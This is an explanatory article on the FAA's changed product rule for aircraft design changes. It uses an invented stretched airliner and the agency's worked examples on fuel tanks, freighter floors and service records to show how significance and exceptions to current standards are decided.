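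Paragraph (c) originally covered non-rotorcraft aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less and non-turbine rotorcraft of 3,000 pounds or less. The current text also includes certain low-speed airplanes. For all of these, the analysis starts from the regulations in the existing type certificate, as it did before 2000. The FAA can require a later amendment if it finds the change significant in a particular area. The applicant can still try to show that the amendment would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

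The agency thought this would work because light aircraft, the changes made to them and the standards they must meet are usually simpler, so its engineers could identify the appropriate standards fairly easily. It expected about 17% of applications to qualify, nearly all from small firms, and estimated that applicants would save $12.3 million in administrative costs over 20 years. Applicants would still have to pay to comply with any later standard the FAA required, and the agency expected the final level of safety to be the same as under the main rule.

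This arrangement nearly disappeared in the guidance. According to *FAA issues tougher standards for GA alterations*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), FAA staff wanted to start from the latest amendments for light aircraft too, then look for reasons to accept earlier ones. AOPA lobbied against this and said that FAA management agreed with it in August 2001. The FAA published draft guidance on small aircraft the following April. AOPA still opposed the rule as a whole, arguing that the FAA had presented no specific safety data to support it.

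### Limits on keeping older standards

An exception never allows a standard older than the one in the existing certification basis, so a manufacturer that has moved to a newer standard for one change cannot return to the old one for a later change.

An applicant also may not use a standard older than a related requirement in section 25.2, which contains special retroactive requirements for transport category airplanes, or in the equivalent sections for rotorcraft. Paragraph (g), which the FAA added in 2007, requires applicants to meet Part 26. An applicant can avoid a Part 26 provision only by meeting a corresponding Part 25 amendment issued on the same date or later.

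The FAA can also impose retroactive requirements when nobody has proposed a change. After a fuel tank explosion caused the 1996 TWA 800 accident, the FAA required holders of type certificates and STCs to re-examine the fuel tank systems of existing transport airplanes that carried at least 30 passengers or 7,500 pounds of payload. The requirement took effect in June 2001 (FAA 2002). Rules like this partly fill the gap that the CAA identified, because they can cover areas that section 21.101 does not. But the FAA has to write each one separately and justify its cost for the existing fleet.

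Paragraph (d) covers novel or unusual features for which even the latest standards are inadequate. The FAA writes special conditions for these features, as it did before 2000, but the conditions must now meet a higher benchmark, a level of safety equal to that of the standards in force on the date of application. The new display in the 1965 airplane would have to be as safe as current rules require. Under the FAA's 2001 guidance, the need for a special condition does not by itself make a change significant or substantial.

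Finally, paragraph (e) prevents a company from applying early to lock in a set of standards and then taking as long as it likes. The time limits are the same as for a new type certificate, five years for transport category aircraft and three for other products. If the company misses the deadline, it can file a new application or extend the old one, but an extension moves the application date forward. In the FAA's example, a company applies in 2000 to change a transport airplane and later realises that it will not finish until 2007. It must then use an application date no earlier than 2002 and take account of any amendments made in those two years. The date used to determine the latest standards is therefore never more than five years before the FAA approves the change, or three years for other products.

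### The correction of 2012

The 2000 text contained a drafting mistake. It required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied, and Part 21 defines a product as an entire aircraft, engine or propeller. Read literally, the rule required a company that added a cargo door to show that the whole airplane met the standards. The exceptions allowed older standards for the parts the door did not affect, but the company would still have had to show again that those parts complied.

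Neither the FAA nor applicants had worked this way before or after 2000. In December 2012 the FAA therefore replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", effective February 4, 2013. It made the same correction in section 21.97, which covers the approval of major changes. Because the amendment matched the rule to existing practice, the FAA expected almost no economic effect.

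A company still had to consider the areas its change affected. If it added a cargo door, for example, it had to consider the load on the frame or floor elsewhere in the fuselage. In its March 2013 reply to comments, the FAA defined affected areas more precisely, using the example of a new fitting for a passenger seat. The company must address the rules on static and dynamic loads because the fitting affects the seat's structure, but it need not address the separate rule on the seat's fabric, which the fitting does not affect.

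Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, worried that the new wording would weaken the test for significance. If applicants only had to consider affected areas, they might judge each change by its effect on a single system, or divide a large project into several changes and assess each separately. The FAA replied that Transport Canada had confused two issues. The correction limited the parts for which an applicant had to show compliance, but the agency would still judge significance for the product as a whole and in the context of earlier design changes.

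## A stretched airliner: deciding whether a change is significant

Whether a change is "significant" largely determines which standards the changed aircraft must meet, but section 21.101 defines the term only in general terms. The FAA's 2016 guidance gives the detail in an eight-step procedure and long tables of examples that it shares with the regulators of Brazil, Canada and the European Union. The guidance is an advisory circular, so it is not binding. The FAA still listed it as active in May 2026.

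The steps are as follows:

1. Identify the baseline product and the proposed changes.
2. Check that the change is not substantial.
3. Decide whether to accept the latest standards.
4. Sort the changes into related and unrelated groups.
5. Decide whether each group is significant.
6. List the affected areas and propose a version of each standard.
7. Consider whether the latest standards would add materially to safety and be practical.
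8. Check that the resulting certification basis is adequate.

Step 7 is where a company argues for exceptions, and it matters only once a change has turned out to be significant.

The Model 50 is an invented airliner, an all-metal airplane with two engines under a low wing and separate round-dial instruments. Its original maximum takeoff weight was 140,000 pounds. Its maker has since raised the weight twice, by 3 percent and then by 4 percent, and kept the original certification basis both times. The maker now wants to sell a longer version, the Model 60, that carries more passengers. The fuselage will grow by 15 feet, the weight by another 5 percent and the thrust by 6 percent. The maker wants to install a new flight deck at the same time.

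### Choosing the baseline

The maker first has to name the exact airplane it is changing, called the baseline. The FAA wants a single configuration, which can include modifications that it approved at different times. In its outreach slides, the FAA rules out a composite of modules or parts from different models. The baseline can be a future configuration if the maker expects the FAA to approve it before the changed product.

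The model name doesn't show whether a change is significant, because companies choose names for business reasons. The FAA notes that some vastly different aircraft share a name, while some nearly identical ones have different names. Selling the longer airplane as the Model 60 instead of a Model 50 has no bearing on whether the change is significant.

The choice of baseline can affect which old standards remain available. In one of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer builds an airliner without a cabin interior, and its certification basis doesn't include section 25.562, the dynamic seat test. A company then fits an interior under an STC and chooses to meet that test to suit the operator's needs. Later the airplane goes to an operator with different requirements, which replaces the interior. The new seats don't have to meet section 25.562, because each approved change has its own certification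 basis and the new owner can use the unmodified airplane as the baseline. This assumes that the new interior is not a significant change and that the older basis is adequate for it. So despite the ban on returning to older standards, a standard that came with a modification can stop applying when someone removes the modification.

The maker then describes the changes broadly, by purpose, such as "fuselage plug" for an extra section of fuselage. It doesn't need to give complex technical details yet, but it must list every change and affected area, including those for which it plans to reuse approved data. It must also account for earlier relevant changes, such as the two weight increases. If the design evolves during the certification programme, the maker may have to revisit the classification.

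### Ruling out a substantial change

The next check is whether the changed product needs a new type certificate. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), it does if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the product must be almost completely reinvestigated. The section is a single sentence and gives no percentages or examples.

An engineer can often show that a changed airplane complies by arguing that it is similar to the old one. If a new fuselage section has the same frames and skin as its neighbours, for example, the old methods of calculating stress should still work. Under the FAA's guidance, a change is substantial when the models, methods and approaches behind the original findings of compliance can no longer support such an argument.

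For transport airplanes, the FAA lists five kinds of substantial change:

- a different number or location of engines, such as two wing-mounted engines instead of four;
- a low wing instead of a high one;
- an all-composite airplane instead of an all-metal one;
- on larger airplanes, a different tail configuration, such as a T-tail instead of a cruciform one;
- supersonic instead of subsonic flight.

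Going from four engines to two is on the list because an engine failure then takes away half the thrust instead of a quarter, and because much of the old work on performance, control and structural loads no longer applies. The Model 60 keeps its engines, wing position, tail and metal structure, so most of the old evidence remains useful and the change is not substantial. The FAA can also find that a series of smaller changes adds up to a substantial one.

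The difference between substantial and significant changes is partly a matter of degree. An all-composite version of a metal airplane is a substantial change, but changing the primary structure from metal to composite is in the table of significant changes. The FAA has not specified how much of the airplane has to change before a significant change becomes substantial, and its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026) asks for objective criteria.

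At step 3, the maker of the Model 60 could end the inquiry by accepting the latest standards. Those standards would then become the starting point for later related changes in the same area, though the maker could still seek exceptions. It declines because it hopes to keep older standards for some parts of the project.

### Sorting the changes into groups

Changes are related if one cannot exist without another, if they depend on each other, or if one is a prerequisite for another. In an FAA example very close to the Model 60, carrying more passengers requires a fuselage plug, the plug adds weight, and the extra weight may require more thrust. These changes form one group because they serve the same goal.

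The FAA would normally treat the flight deck upgrade as a stand-alone change, even if the company installs it on the same airplane in the same year as the stretch. A longer airplane doesn't necessarily need new avionics, and the purpose of the upgrade is probably just modernisation.

A new cabin interior is grouped with the stretch, because a longer cabin affects how safe occupants are in an emergency landing and how quickly they can get out. The cabin is an affected area even if the maker reuses its existing seats and bins.

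The Model 60's changes therefore fall into two groups, one for the longer airplane and one for the flight deck. The FAA judges each group separately, and a company that uses the FAA's optional decision form should complete one for each group.

### The three automatic criteria

Under the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, a change is automatically significant if it departs from the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions used for certification. In its guidance, the FAA treats these three criteria as the definition of a significant change, although the word "automatically" seems to leave it free to find other changes significant.

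A change to the general configuration makes the airplane distinct from other models, for instance in its performance or in whether major components are interchangeable. Stretching the fuselage does this, and so does cutting a large opening in it for a telescope, which requires extensive structural changes.

The principles of construction concern materials and building methods. A change in these is significant if it affects the whole airplane's operating characteristics or inherent strength and would require extensive reinvestigation. Replacing metal primary structure with composites is significant, but machining a part of the primary structure from one piece instead of assembling it isn't, as long as engineers understand the method well.

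The assumptions used for certification are the evaluations and decisions that led to the original approval. They include design methods, speed and altitude limits, crashworthiness, the aircraft's role and, where necessary, pilot training. Approving an airplane for icing conditions for the first time invalidates some of them. So does reducing the number of pilots along with a flight deck update, because the original approval assumed a particular division of work.

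All three criteria apply to the product as a whole. In its order to staff, the FAA explains that a major change to a single system usually doesn't affect the whole product, although it can if it alters the aircraft's operation, performance or capability. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, so a new engine design may be significant for the engine but not for the airplane, or the other way round.

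The examples below come from the FAA's tables for transport airplanes.

| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four wing-mounted engines replaced with two | Substantial | Nearly all compliance needs a new investigation |
| Longer or shorter cabin | Significant | General configuration and assumptions |
| Metal primary structure replaced with composite | Significant | Principles of construction |
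| Design weight up by more than 10% | Significant | Assumptions |
| Maximum thrust up by more than 10% | Significant | Assumptions |
| Different engine in the same position, with less than 10% more thrust | Not significant | None of the criteria applies |
| Slightly different length after reshaping the nose or tail fairing | Not significant | None of the criteria applies |

The stretch makes the Model 60's main group of changes significant. The 6 percent thrust increase probably would not have been significant by itself, but it belongs to that group, so the latest standards become the starting point for it too.

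The FAA explains that whether a flight deck change is significant depends on the system that feeds the displays, not the displays themselves. In a federated system, each instrument or function has independent equipment. In an integrated system, shared computers and software perform many functions. Replacing a federated avionics system with a highly integrated one is significant because it invalidates assumptions behind the original design. Replacing round dials with electronic displays is not significant if the system remains federated. This explanation is more precise than the FAA's blanket reply on electronic displays in 2000.

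How the crew uses the equipment also matters. A touchscreen typically doesn't invalidate the original assumptions, but voice-activated controls probably would. The maker will have two significant groups of changes if the Model 60 gets a highly integrated system, but only the stretch will be significant if it gets independent electronic displays.

The 10 percent thresholds appear in the guidance and not in the rule, so they are less firm than they look. The entry for a different engine applies only if the principle of propulsion stays the same. If the maker has to move the engine to fit a different size, the effect on handling and performance could make the change significant. A turbofan with a wider nacelle can be significant even without more thrust, though a small increase in diameter is not. The transport tables have no entry for weight increases of less than 10 percent, so a company still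 has to show that a 9 percent increase leaves the old assumptions valid.

The FAA also bars its staff from classifying a change as significant on the grounds that a later amendment is important. An engineer who thinks the latest seat standard would save lives must still base the classification on what the change does to the airplane.

### Counting earlier changes

Suppose the maker drops the stretch, thrust increase and flight deck and asks only for the 5 percent weight increase. That alone is well below 10 percent, but the earlier increases count too. In the FAA's guidance, which uses these same numbers, a proposed 5 percent increase counts as about 12 percent when it follows increases of 4 and 3 percent that did not upgrade the certification basis.

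The exact figure is slightly higher because each increase builds on the last:

1.03 × 1.04 × 1.05 = 1.125

The Model 50's maximum weight went from 140,000 pounds to 144,200 and then to 149,968. The new proposal would raise it to about 157,466 pounds, 12.5 percent above the original. This is over the 10 percent threshold, so the weight increase would be significant even without the stretch.

The count includes only increases made after the company last adopted newer versions of the relevant standards. If the maker had adopted current standards for the affected areas when it made the 3 percent increase, only the 4 and 5 percent increases would count, and their combined 9.2 percent is below the 10 percent threshold. The FAA wants companies to move to newer standards, and doing so restarts the count. A company that takes a 9 percent increase on the old standards can add only about 0.9 percent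 more before reaching the threshold.

The FAA applies this separately to each area and standard. In another of its examples, a manufacturer derives a second model from the original airplane and a third from the second, but section 25.571, on damage tolerance, stays at the version used for the original because the company obtained an exception. Anyone proposing to change the third model has to consider the combined effect of both earlier steps on damage tolerance, even if newer versions of other standards now apply.

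Under the FAA's order, earlier changes count however they were approved, including those made under STCs, through service bulletins (a manufacturer's instructions to operators) and through field approvals. A modifier may therefore have to account for work by companies it has never dealt with.

The FAA's slides illustrate this with the earlier example of the visual-flight helicopter with three separate STCs. A fourth company applies for an "umbrella STC" that requires all three modifications together and removes the visual-flight restriction. The company has to consider the cumulative effect of those modifications because it wants to use them to give the helicopter a new capability.

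### Splitting and bundling

The maker of the Model 60 could try to split the project by applying for the extra thrust this year, the extra weight next year and the stretch after that. Transport Canada had this worry about the 2012 correction. The maker could also describe the new cabin interior as a separate modernisation project. This would help it keep the older cabin standards, because a new interior is not significant when the fuselage length stays the same.

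Under FAA guidance, a company that plans to change a product in stages should say so when it first applies and describe the effects of the whole series. The FAA then classifies the intended result, not just the first application. If the agency later finds that an application is one of a series of related changes, it re-evaluates them together. The cabin argument fails because the FAA specifically connects the interior to the stretch. Similarly, the FAA treats a redesigned floor as not significant by itself but significant when it is part of converting a passenger airplane to carry cargo.

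Keeping changes separate is often legitimate. If the Model 60 gets independent electronic displays, the maker can keep the existing certification basis for them while the stretch moves to current standards. Grouping the displays with the stretch would impose newer standards on equipment unrelated to the cabin's length.

Bundling usually works against the applicant for this reason, but not always. A company might argue that a change merely results from the stretch and restores what the airplane could already do, because such "secondary" changes qualify for an exception.

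The weakness in these checks is that grouping depends heavily on purpose, which the applicant describes. FAA staff can disagree, and the agency's headquarters division for design and manufacturing decides if local offices can't settle a question about the rule. But staff may not know about a later stage that the company hasn't disclosed, or perhaps hasn't decided on. Accumulation helps when the stages are measured in units that can be added, such as the FAA's own examples of pounds of weight, pounds of thrust and feet of fuselage. It is harder to apply to a series of software or cockpit changes, because there is no obvious total to compare with a limit.

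Judging groups of changes separately could also miss interactions between them. According to the IAWG, an international working group of aviation authorities, Congress told the FAA in 2020 to re-examine whether it evaluated changes from an "integrated whole aircraft system perspective".

### Finding everything the change affects

Once the FAA accepts that the stretch is significant, the maker has to determine which areas of the airliner it affects. The FAA's shortest test is that an area is affected if it needs a new finding of compliance, regardless of which version of the standard applies.

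Physical changes are the easier half. The maker lists each one with the standards that apply to it. For each standard, it records the version in the existing certification basis and the version in force on the application date. In the FAA's example, a company adds winglets (upturned surfaces at the wingtips) and changes the mounting of an actuator that moves the slats on the front of the wing. The company lists the structural standards for the actuator but not the electrical ones, because the actuator's electrical system is unaffected.

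Functional changes are easier to miss. The same winglets increase the loads on the wing box, the main structure inside the wing. The box is already strong enough, so the company doesn't alter it, but the greater loads make it an affected area for structural purposes. In another example, a company adds a fuel tank and a fuel conditioning unit. These change how fuel moves around the airplane and how the gauges measure it, so the entire fuel system may be affected, including tanks the company didn't alter.

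The FAA provides six questions to help find such effects, and a "yes" to any one of them is enough. The first three cover whether the area differs from the baseline, whether a significant change to the whole product affects it, and whether a change to its system affects how it functions. The other three cover whether the area has to meet a wider requirement that is part of the change, whether characteristics of the whole product are affected, and whether the existing compliance is now invalid.

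A partial list for the Model 60 might look like this, if the maker strengthens the slat actuator mounts for the higher weight and changes nothing else on the wing:

| Area | Effect of the stretch | Standards before any exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| New fuselage sections | New structure | Latest |
| Wing box | Same parts, higher loads | Latest for structure |
| Slat actuators | Stronger mounts, same electrical system | Latest for structure, existing for electrical |
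| Takeoff performance and handling | Heavier, longer airplane with more thrust | Latest |
| Emergency evacuation | More passengers in a longer cabin | Latest |

The maker then combines its physical and functional lists and arranges them by regulation, because that is how the FAA normally presents a certification basis. The maker can keep an area on the old standards as unaffected only if it gives the FAA an acceptable justification. This puts the burden of justification on the company that would benefit from overlooking something, but FAA staff still need to know the airplane well enough to notice what is missing.

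### Checking that the old standards are adequate

A change that is not significant can use the older standards only if they are adequate. The FAA checks the adequacy of every proposed certification basis at step 8. The standards must provide an appropriate level of safety for the intended change, and the change must not create unsafe features.

Suppose the maker chooses independent electronic displays for the Model 60, one of which shows flight-critical air data. The FAA classes the change as not significant, so the existing certification basis would normally apply. But if the airplane dates from a time when pilots relied on mechanical instruments, that basis may not require such equipment to be protected from lightning or from the strong radio fields near radars and transmitters. The FAA's guidance describes a nearly identical case, and the agency requires the newer protection standards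 even though the change is not significant.

Long-distance flying is another example. An airline needs special approval to fly a twin-engine airplane far from any airport where it could divert, and the airplane's design may also need approval for these extended operations. If the design already has this approval, a change that doesn't extend the airplane's diversion time is normally not significant. But some older approvals rest on FAA policy from before the agency adopted formal design standards for extended operations. That policy is inadequate for evaluating the change, so the company has to meet the newer standards.

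The guidance is more lenient on special conditions than the rule appears to be. If a change is not significant, its special conditions need only be consistent with the certification basis that the FAA and the company have agreed on, not with the standards in force on the application date. An unusual cabin feature on an airplane with a 1980s certification basis could therefore receive a special condition aimed at a 1980s level of safety, much as it would have before 2000.

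A company that voluntarily chooses a later standard must still meet any directly related ones, as it had to before 2000.

The adequacy check gives the FAA considerable discretion, since "appropriate level of safety" has no numerical definition. Staff can also argue at this stage that a particular protection is important, which they may not do when they classify the change. An engineer can't classify the Model 60's displays as a significant change on the grounds that lightning protection is important, but can refuse a certification basis that leaves the displays unprotected.

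## Fuel tanks and cargo floors: how exceptions to current standards are justified

The latest standards apply to every area affected by the Model 60's stretch, but the maker can ask to use an older version for any of them. Section 21.101(b)(3) in the eCFR allows this if the FAA finds either that the latest standard would make no material difference to the product's safety or that complying with it would be impractical. The FAA considers each standard separately, so the maker could get an exception for the wing box but not for the emergency exits.

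### What a company may and may not argue

The first ground, which concerns only safety, applies under the FAA guidance when the existing design, or experience with it, shows a level of safety comparable to what the latest standard would provide. A company also doesn't have to comply with amendments that only correct trivial errors, consolidate text or clarify an existing requirement.

A company can argue cost only under the second ground, where the latest standard would make the product materially safer but the company argues that the gain is too small to justify the expense. It can count the cost of redesigning the part and showing that the new part complies, but not money it spent on earlier changes to the product. It must also subtract whatever it would have spent anyway to meet the existing certification basis.

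The FAA rejects two other arguments that a standard is impractical. A company can't cite its small size or lack of money, and it can't cite the cost of changing drawings and compliance documents. The first argument would give poorer applicants a stronger claim to use older standards, and the second would give almost every applicant some claim, because a new version of a rule nearly always requires new paperwork.

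The agency admits that clear criteria for impracticality are difficult to give. In its experience, the argument works best when both sides agree early that the effort would be out of proportion to a small safety gain, and that this is clear without a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A review of transport projects found that some successful applicants had changed their designs until they nearly complied with the latest standard. A company can also argue that a complex redesign would give the new model different parts and manufacturing processes from the rest of its family. It would then need to show that the existing fleet has no history of the problem the new standard addresses.

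The FAA typically assumes that the latest standards would add little to safety or be impractical for aircraft in the restricted category, which it approves only for special purposes such as crop spraying. It still requires later standards if the old ones are inadequate for the change.

An exception changes only which version of a rule applies. The FAA generally expects a company to follow current FAA guidance on how to show compliance, even with an older version. Airlines must still meet any separate operating rules that apply to the aircraft's equipment.

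### The seven steps, applied to fuel tank covers

The FAA offers a seven-step procedure for justifying an exception on either ground. It opens with a notional graph of safety benefit against resources. The idea is that some improvements provide much more safety for the money than others, so there should be a point at which a company has achieved most of the possible benefit at a reasonable cost, and the procedure is meant to find it. Companies can use other methods, but regulators in other countries may not accept the results.

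In the FAA's first worked example, a manufacturer stretches a transport airplane by 20 feet. The longer airplane is heavier, so the manufacturer replaces its two-wheel landing gear with four-wheel gear, which changes where debris from the wheels strikes the wing. The manufacturer wants to keep the existing fuel tank access covers and argues that redesigning them would be impractical.

The first step is to identify the rule and the two versions being compared. The airplane's certification basis predates Amendment 25-69, which required fuel tank access covers to resist fire and to minimise penetration by likely objects. The second step is to identify the hazard, and the FAA suggests looking in the preamble, its published explanation of the rule. Pieces of tires and engines had hit and broken covers in service. In one accident, runway debris broke a cover and started a fire that destroyed the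 airplane and killed people.

The third and fourth steps cover the consequences of the hazard and how often they occur. In 200 million departures of large jets, there had been one accident in which more than 10 percent of the passengers died and one that caused injuries. The applicant must also predict the future rate, because it may differ from the past rate. In this case, the FAA saw no reason to expect much difference between the two.

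In the fifth step, the applicant estimates how well full compliance would deal with the hazard. The FAA provides five ratings, from eliminating the hazard in all cases to dealing with part of it while creating negative side effects. It acknowledges that ratings are usually subjective and wants applicants to document their assumptions. An applicant who concludes that the latest standard adds nothing material can skip the next step, which covers costs. The stronger covers received the second-highest rating because they would prevent the accident in all likely cases but not in every conceivable one.

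The sixth step compares costs with savings. Costs include labor, new facilities, materials, extra fuel and lost revenue, for instance if the airplane can carry fewer passengers. Savings come from avoiding the lawsuits and investigations that follow an accident, and from certifying one design for several countries at once. For the covers, the FAA expected slightly higher labor costs and negligible other costs. The seventh step is to document the conclusion. In this case, the FAA concluded that complying would be practical, so the manufacturer did not get its exception.

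The FAA's cost estimate may be too low. The agency used the cost of putting such covers on a newly developed airplane, but this manufacturer already had a wing and its own covers. The same procedure warns that adding a feature to an existing design may cost more.

A better estimate would probably not have changed the result, because a separate operating rule requires airlines to have the stronger covers. The FAA also considers weak covers an unsafe feature wherever debris is likely to strike, which is enough by itself to prevent approval. The example shows how the steps work, but it gives little idea of how the FAA would decide a close case.

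### The freighter floor

The FAA's second example is closer. A company seeks an STC to convert a passenger airplane into a freighter. If a hole suddenly opens in a pressurised fuselage, air rushes out of one compartment faster than another, and the pressure difference can break the floor and damage the systems running through it.

Section 25.365 requires the structure to withstand this. Amendment 25-54 added a formula for the size of hole that the designer must assume, which gave 5.74 square feet for this airplane. The original airplane had been certified for a hole of 1.1 square feet. With the company's reinforcements, the floor could survive a hole of 3.65 square feet in the forward area and 2.65 in the aft area.

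Only the hole size was in dispute. The company agreed to meet a later requirement on air escaping into unpressurised areas, and another amendment made no difference because it concerned altitudes above 45,000 feet, which this airplane could not reach in normal operation.

Four relevant accidents had occurred in 200 million departures. Two killed more than 10 percent of the people on board, one killed a smaller share, and one caused only injuries. The FAA gave full compliance its highest effectiveness rating, so the company had little basis to argue that the standard added nothing to safety. But meeting the standard would have required major modifications to the floor beams, and the FAA granted the exception because compliance was impractical. The certification basis for section 25.365 stayed at Amendment 25-0, the original version.

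The FAA described the design as nearly in full compliance with Amendment 25-54. That seems generous, since the largest hole the aft floor could withstand was less than half the required size. The agency's better argument is that the reinforced floor could survive a hole more than twice as large as the original could, which it considered a significant improvement over the passenger airplanes already in service.

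### Fuel tank ignition

The third example is another 20-foot stretch, for which the manufacturer has to alter wiring throughout the airplane, including in the fuel tank system. The FAA adopted Amendment 25-102 in 2001, after the TWA 800 explosion killed 230 people. The amendment explicitly requires a manufacturer to show that its design prevents ignition sources in the tanks. It also requires airworthiness limitations, which in this case are mandatory maintenance instructions that keep the protective features working.

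By 1998, an advisory group had counted 16 fuel tank explosions, in which 539 people died. The FAA added two later explosions to the count. A Thai Airways airplane exploded on the ground in 2001, killing one person, and a wing tank on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 727 exploded in 2006 without causing a fire or injuries.

The new standard was less effective than the one for access covers. The FAA had estimated that its ignition requirements, together with the airworthiness directives from its review of existing fuel tanks, would prevent 25 to 75 percent of explosions, with a median of 50 percent. But complying took little extra work, because the FAA's earlier policy already called for the failure analysis. The main extra task was to write and implement the airworthiness limitations. The FAA found that meeting the latest standard was practical and refused the exception.

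### Why one exception succeeded and two failed

In each example, the applicant expects to build at least 2,000 airplanes. The stretched airliners would make five flights a day and the freighters two. The FAA notes that accidents will statistically occur if nobody deals with the hazard, but it doesn't calculate how many. The calculation is simple. For the tank covers, it is the accident rate per departure multiplied by the number of flights in a year:

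(2 ÷ 200,000,000) × 2,000 × 5 × 365 = 0.0365 accidents a year

The table gives the results for all three fleets.

| | Fuel tank covers | Freighter floor | Fuel tank ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in 200 million departures | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Flights a year by 2,000 airplanes | 3.65 million | 1.46 million | 3.65 million |
| Expected accidents a year | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.33 |
| Average time between accidents | 27 years | 34 years | 3 years |
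| Cost of meeting the latest standard | Minor | Major changes to floor beams | Minor |
| Exception | Refused | Granted | Refused |

These figures are rough. They assume that all 2,000 airplanes are in service at once and that each is as likely to have an accident as the average large jet. The FAA also uses 200 million departures for all three hazards, although the fuel tank explosions continued until 2006 and one of them hurt nobody.

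The freighter has the lowest expected number of accidents, but it is only slightly below the airliner with the old tank covers, and only because freighters fly less. Per departure, the floor hazard had caused twice as many accidents as the covers, and the freighter fleet would have the higher total if each freighter also flew five times a day. Accident rates alone therefore don't explain why the FAA allowed the old floor standard and refused the old cover standard.

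These cases differ in how much the fix costs relative to its benefit. Suppose each accident costs $200 million in lives and property (an invented round figure) and the airplanes fly for 25 years. Eliminating the floor hazard would then be worth about $73,000 per freighter, while eliminating the cover hazard would be worth about $91,000 per airliner and preventing half of the tank explosions about $410,000. Major changes to floor beams could easily cost more than $73,000 per airplane, and the company's reinforcements had already provided some of the benefit. Slightly stronger covers or a set of maintenance instructions should cost much less than the benefit they provide.

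A freighter also carries far fewer people than an airliner, so an accident would probably kill fewer. The FAA leaves this out of its example, though it would strengthen the case for the exception.

The FAA gives no dollar figures in its examples, so the procedure is hard to check. Two engineers could agree on the accident history and still disagree about whether an expense is major. The freighter company's estimate of the floor work would matter a great deal, and the company would have the best information about the cost and a reason to overstate it.

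### What a good service record proves

A company can also cite the existing fleet's service record, usually to argue that the latest standard would not materially improve safety. The FAA wants this evidence to be sufficient and relevant to the specific hazard. It expects companies to draw on accident and incident reports, repairs, airworthiness directives, warranty claims and flight hours, and to show that the data are representative. It also expects them to analyse how the part could fail and run further tests where necessary. Data from aircraft of similar design can help.

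In the FAA's example, a manufacturer is developing a derivative of an airliner and wants to keep a fuel valve for the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that supplies power when the main engines are off. The valve complies with an earlier version of the rule, Amendment 25-11, but doesn't show its position to the crew. Amendment 25-40 required the cockpit to show whether such a valve is open, closed or moving. If the APU repeatedly fails to start, fuel can build up and catch fire.

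Assuming one start and stop of the auxiliary power unit (APU) per flight, the manufacturer calculates that the valve has operated over 100 million times with acceptable results. The system also checks the valve each time the APU starts. If the valve is in the wrong position, the system aborts the start, displays a message in the cockpit and prevents further attempts. The derivative has an improved control unit that alerts the crew when the valve malfunctions. The FAA presents this as a case where service experience supports an exception.

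The 100 million operations are less convincing than they look, because they show that the valve usually works, while the newer rule is meant to help the crew when it doesn't. The relevant experience is what happened after failed starts, which must have been far fewer. The automatic lockout seems the stronger argument, because it prevents the repeated attempts that cause fuel to build up.

Service records are much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Suppose an airliner model has made 10 million flights and is exactly as prone to fuel tank explosions as the FAA's figures for all large jets suggest. The expected number of explosions is 0.9. If explosions occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability that the model has had none is e^−0.9, or about 41 percent. The probability of a clean record is 82 percent for the floor accidents and 90 percent for the cover accidents. Because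 an average model could easily have a clean record, its maker couldn't use that record to show that the model was safer than average.

An accident-free record becomes good evidence only after many more flights. An ordinary airplane would have less than a 5 percent chance of avoiding an accident only after enough flights to expect about three accidents. That is about 33 million flights for tank explosions, 150 million for floor accidents and 300 million for cover accidents. The last figure exceeds the FAA's entire record of 200 million departures. A fleet of 2,000 airplanes, each making five flights a day, would need about 82 years to reach it.

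The parts differ in how often ordinary flying tests them. A valve has to work every time the APU starts, so each flight provides some evidence. A tank cover is tested only when something hits it, and a floor only when the cabin suddenly loses pressure, so millions of uneventful flights may provide almost no evidence of how either would perform.

The FAA's requirements partly address this. The agency wants evidence specific to the hazard, and repair reports can reveal damage that nearly caused an accident. A company whose tank covers have been dented but not broken has learned more than one whose covers have never been hit. The FAA also maintains its position from 2000 that a good record does not justify an exception to a standard meant to correct that design. But it sets no minimum number of flights or statistical confidence level, and decides case by case how much experience is enough.

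Evidence is most limited for helicopters and small airplanes, many of which fly relatively little. When there is too little flight data, the FAA allows their makers to rely on other sources, such as warranty records, parts usage and service bulletins. These sources are reasonable for common faults, because a part that often breaks will appear in the repair records, but they are much less reassuring for a failure that might occur once in several million flights.

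### Features that go beyond the old standard

The freighter's floor and the APU's lockout both exceeded the old standard but did not fully meet the new one. The FAA can accept such a feature to support an exception on either ground.

It gives the example of a company that adds winglets to a transport airplane. The new structure needs a few more fasteners in the wing fuel tanks, and Amendment 25-102 requires lightning protection there. The company covers the ends of the fasteners inside the tank with cap seals, which exceed the older requirement but don't meet the newer one. If the company can show that full compliance would not make the airplane materially safer, the FAA can accept the seals and grant an exception.

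The company must then include the feature in the changed design, and the FAA records it in the certification basis where necessary. Without that record, someone modifying the aircraft later might replace the sealed fasteners with ordinary ones, unaware that the exception depended on the seals. The description must be detailed enough for others to preserve the feature, but it can't disclose proprietary information.

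Regulators call these features "additional design requirements and conditions". According to the *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) from the FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a change or repair that reduces the safety these features provide also invalidates the exception. The features apply only to the particular design, so another manufacturer can't cite the cap seals as a precedent. The committee also found that the FAA had granted such exceptions without formally using the term in its directives or guidance, and acknowledged regulators' concern that companies might be treated inconsistently.

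### Secondary changes and matching parts

A large design change often requires small ones that the company would not otherwise make. When the Model 60's fuselage gets longer, for example, a hydraulic line to the tail must get longer too, although it does the same job as before. The FAA calls such a small change secondary if its only purpose is to restore what the airplane could already do. Secondary changes qualify for an exception because complying with the latest standard would not contribute materially to safety.

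A secondary change must have no purpose by itself and no effect on the function or capacity of the areas involved. It must not require new operating limitations, changes to the flight manual or maintenance instructions, or a special condition or exemption. The company needs to provide only minimal justification for the classification. The FAA's position is that a change isn't secondary if classifying it that way takes much argument.

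A longer air duct that also supplies the Model 60's new passengers would fail this test because it adds capacity. The fuel tank wiring in the FAA's third example doesn't qualify as a secondary change either, even though the manufacturer altered it only to suit the longer fuselage. Meeting the latest standard would have made the airplane materially safer and required new maintenance instructions, and either effect is enough to disqualify a change under the FAA's definition.

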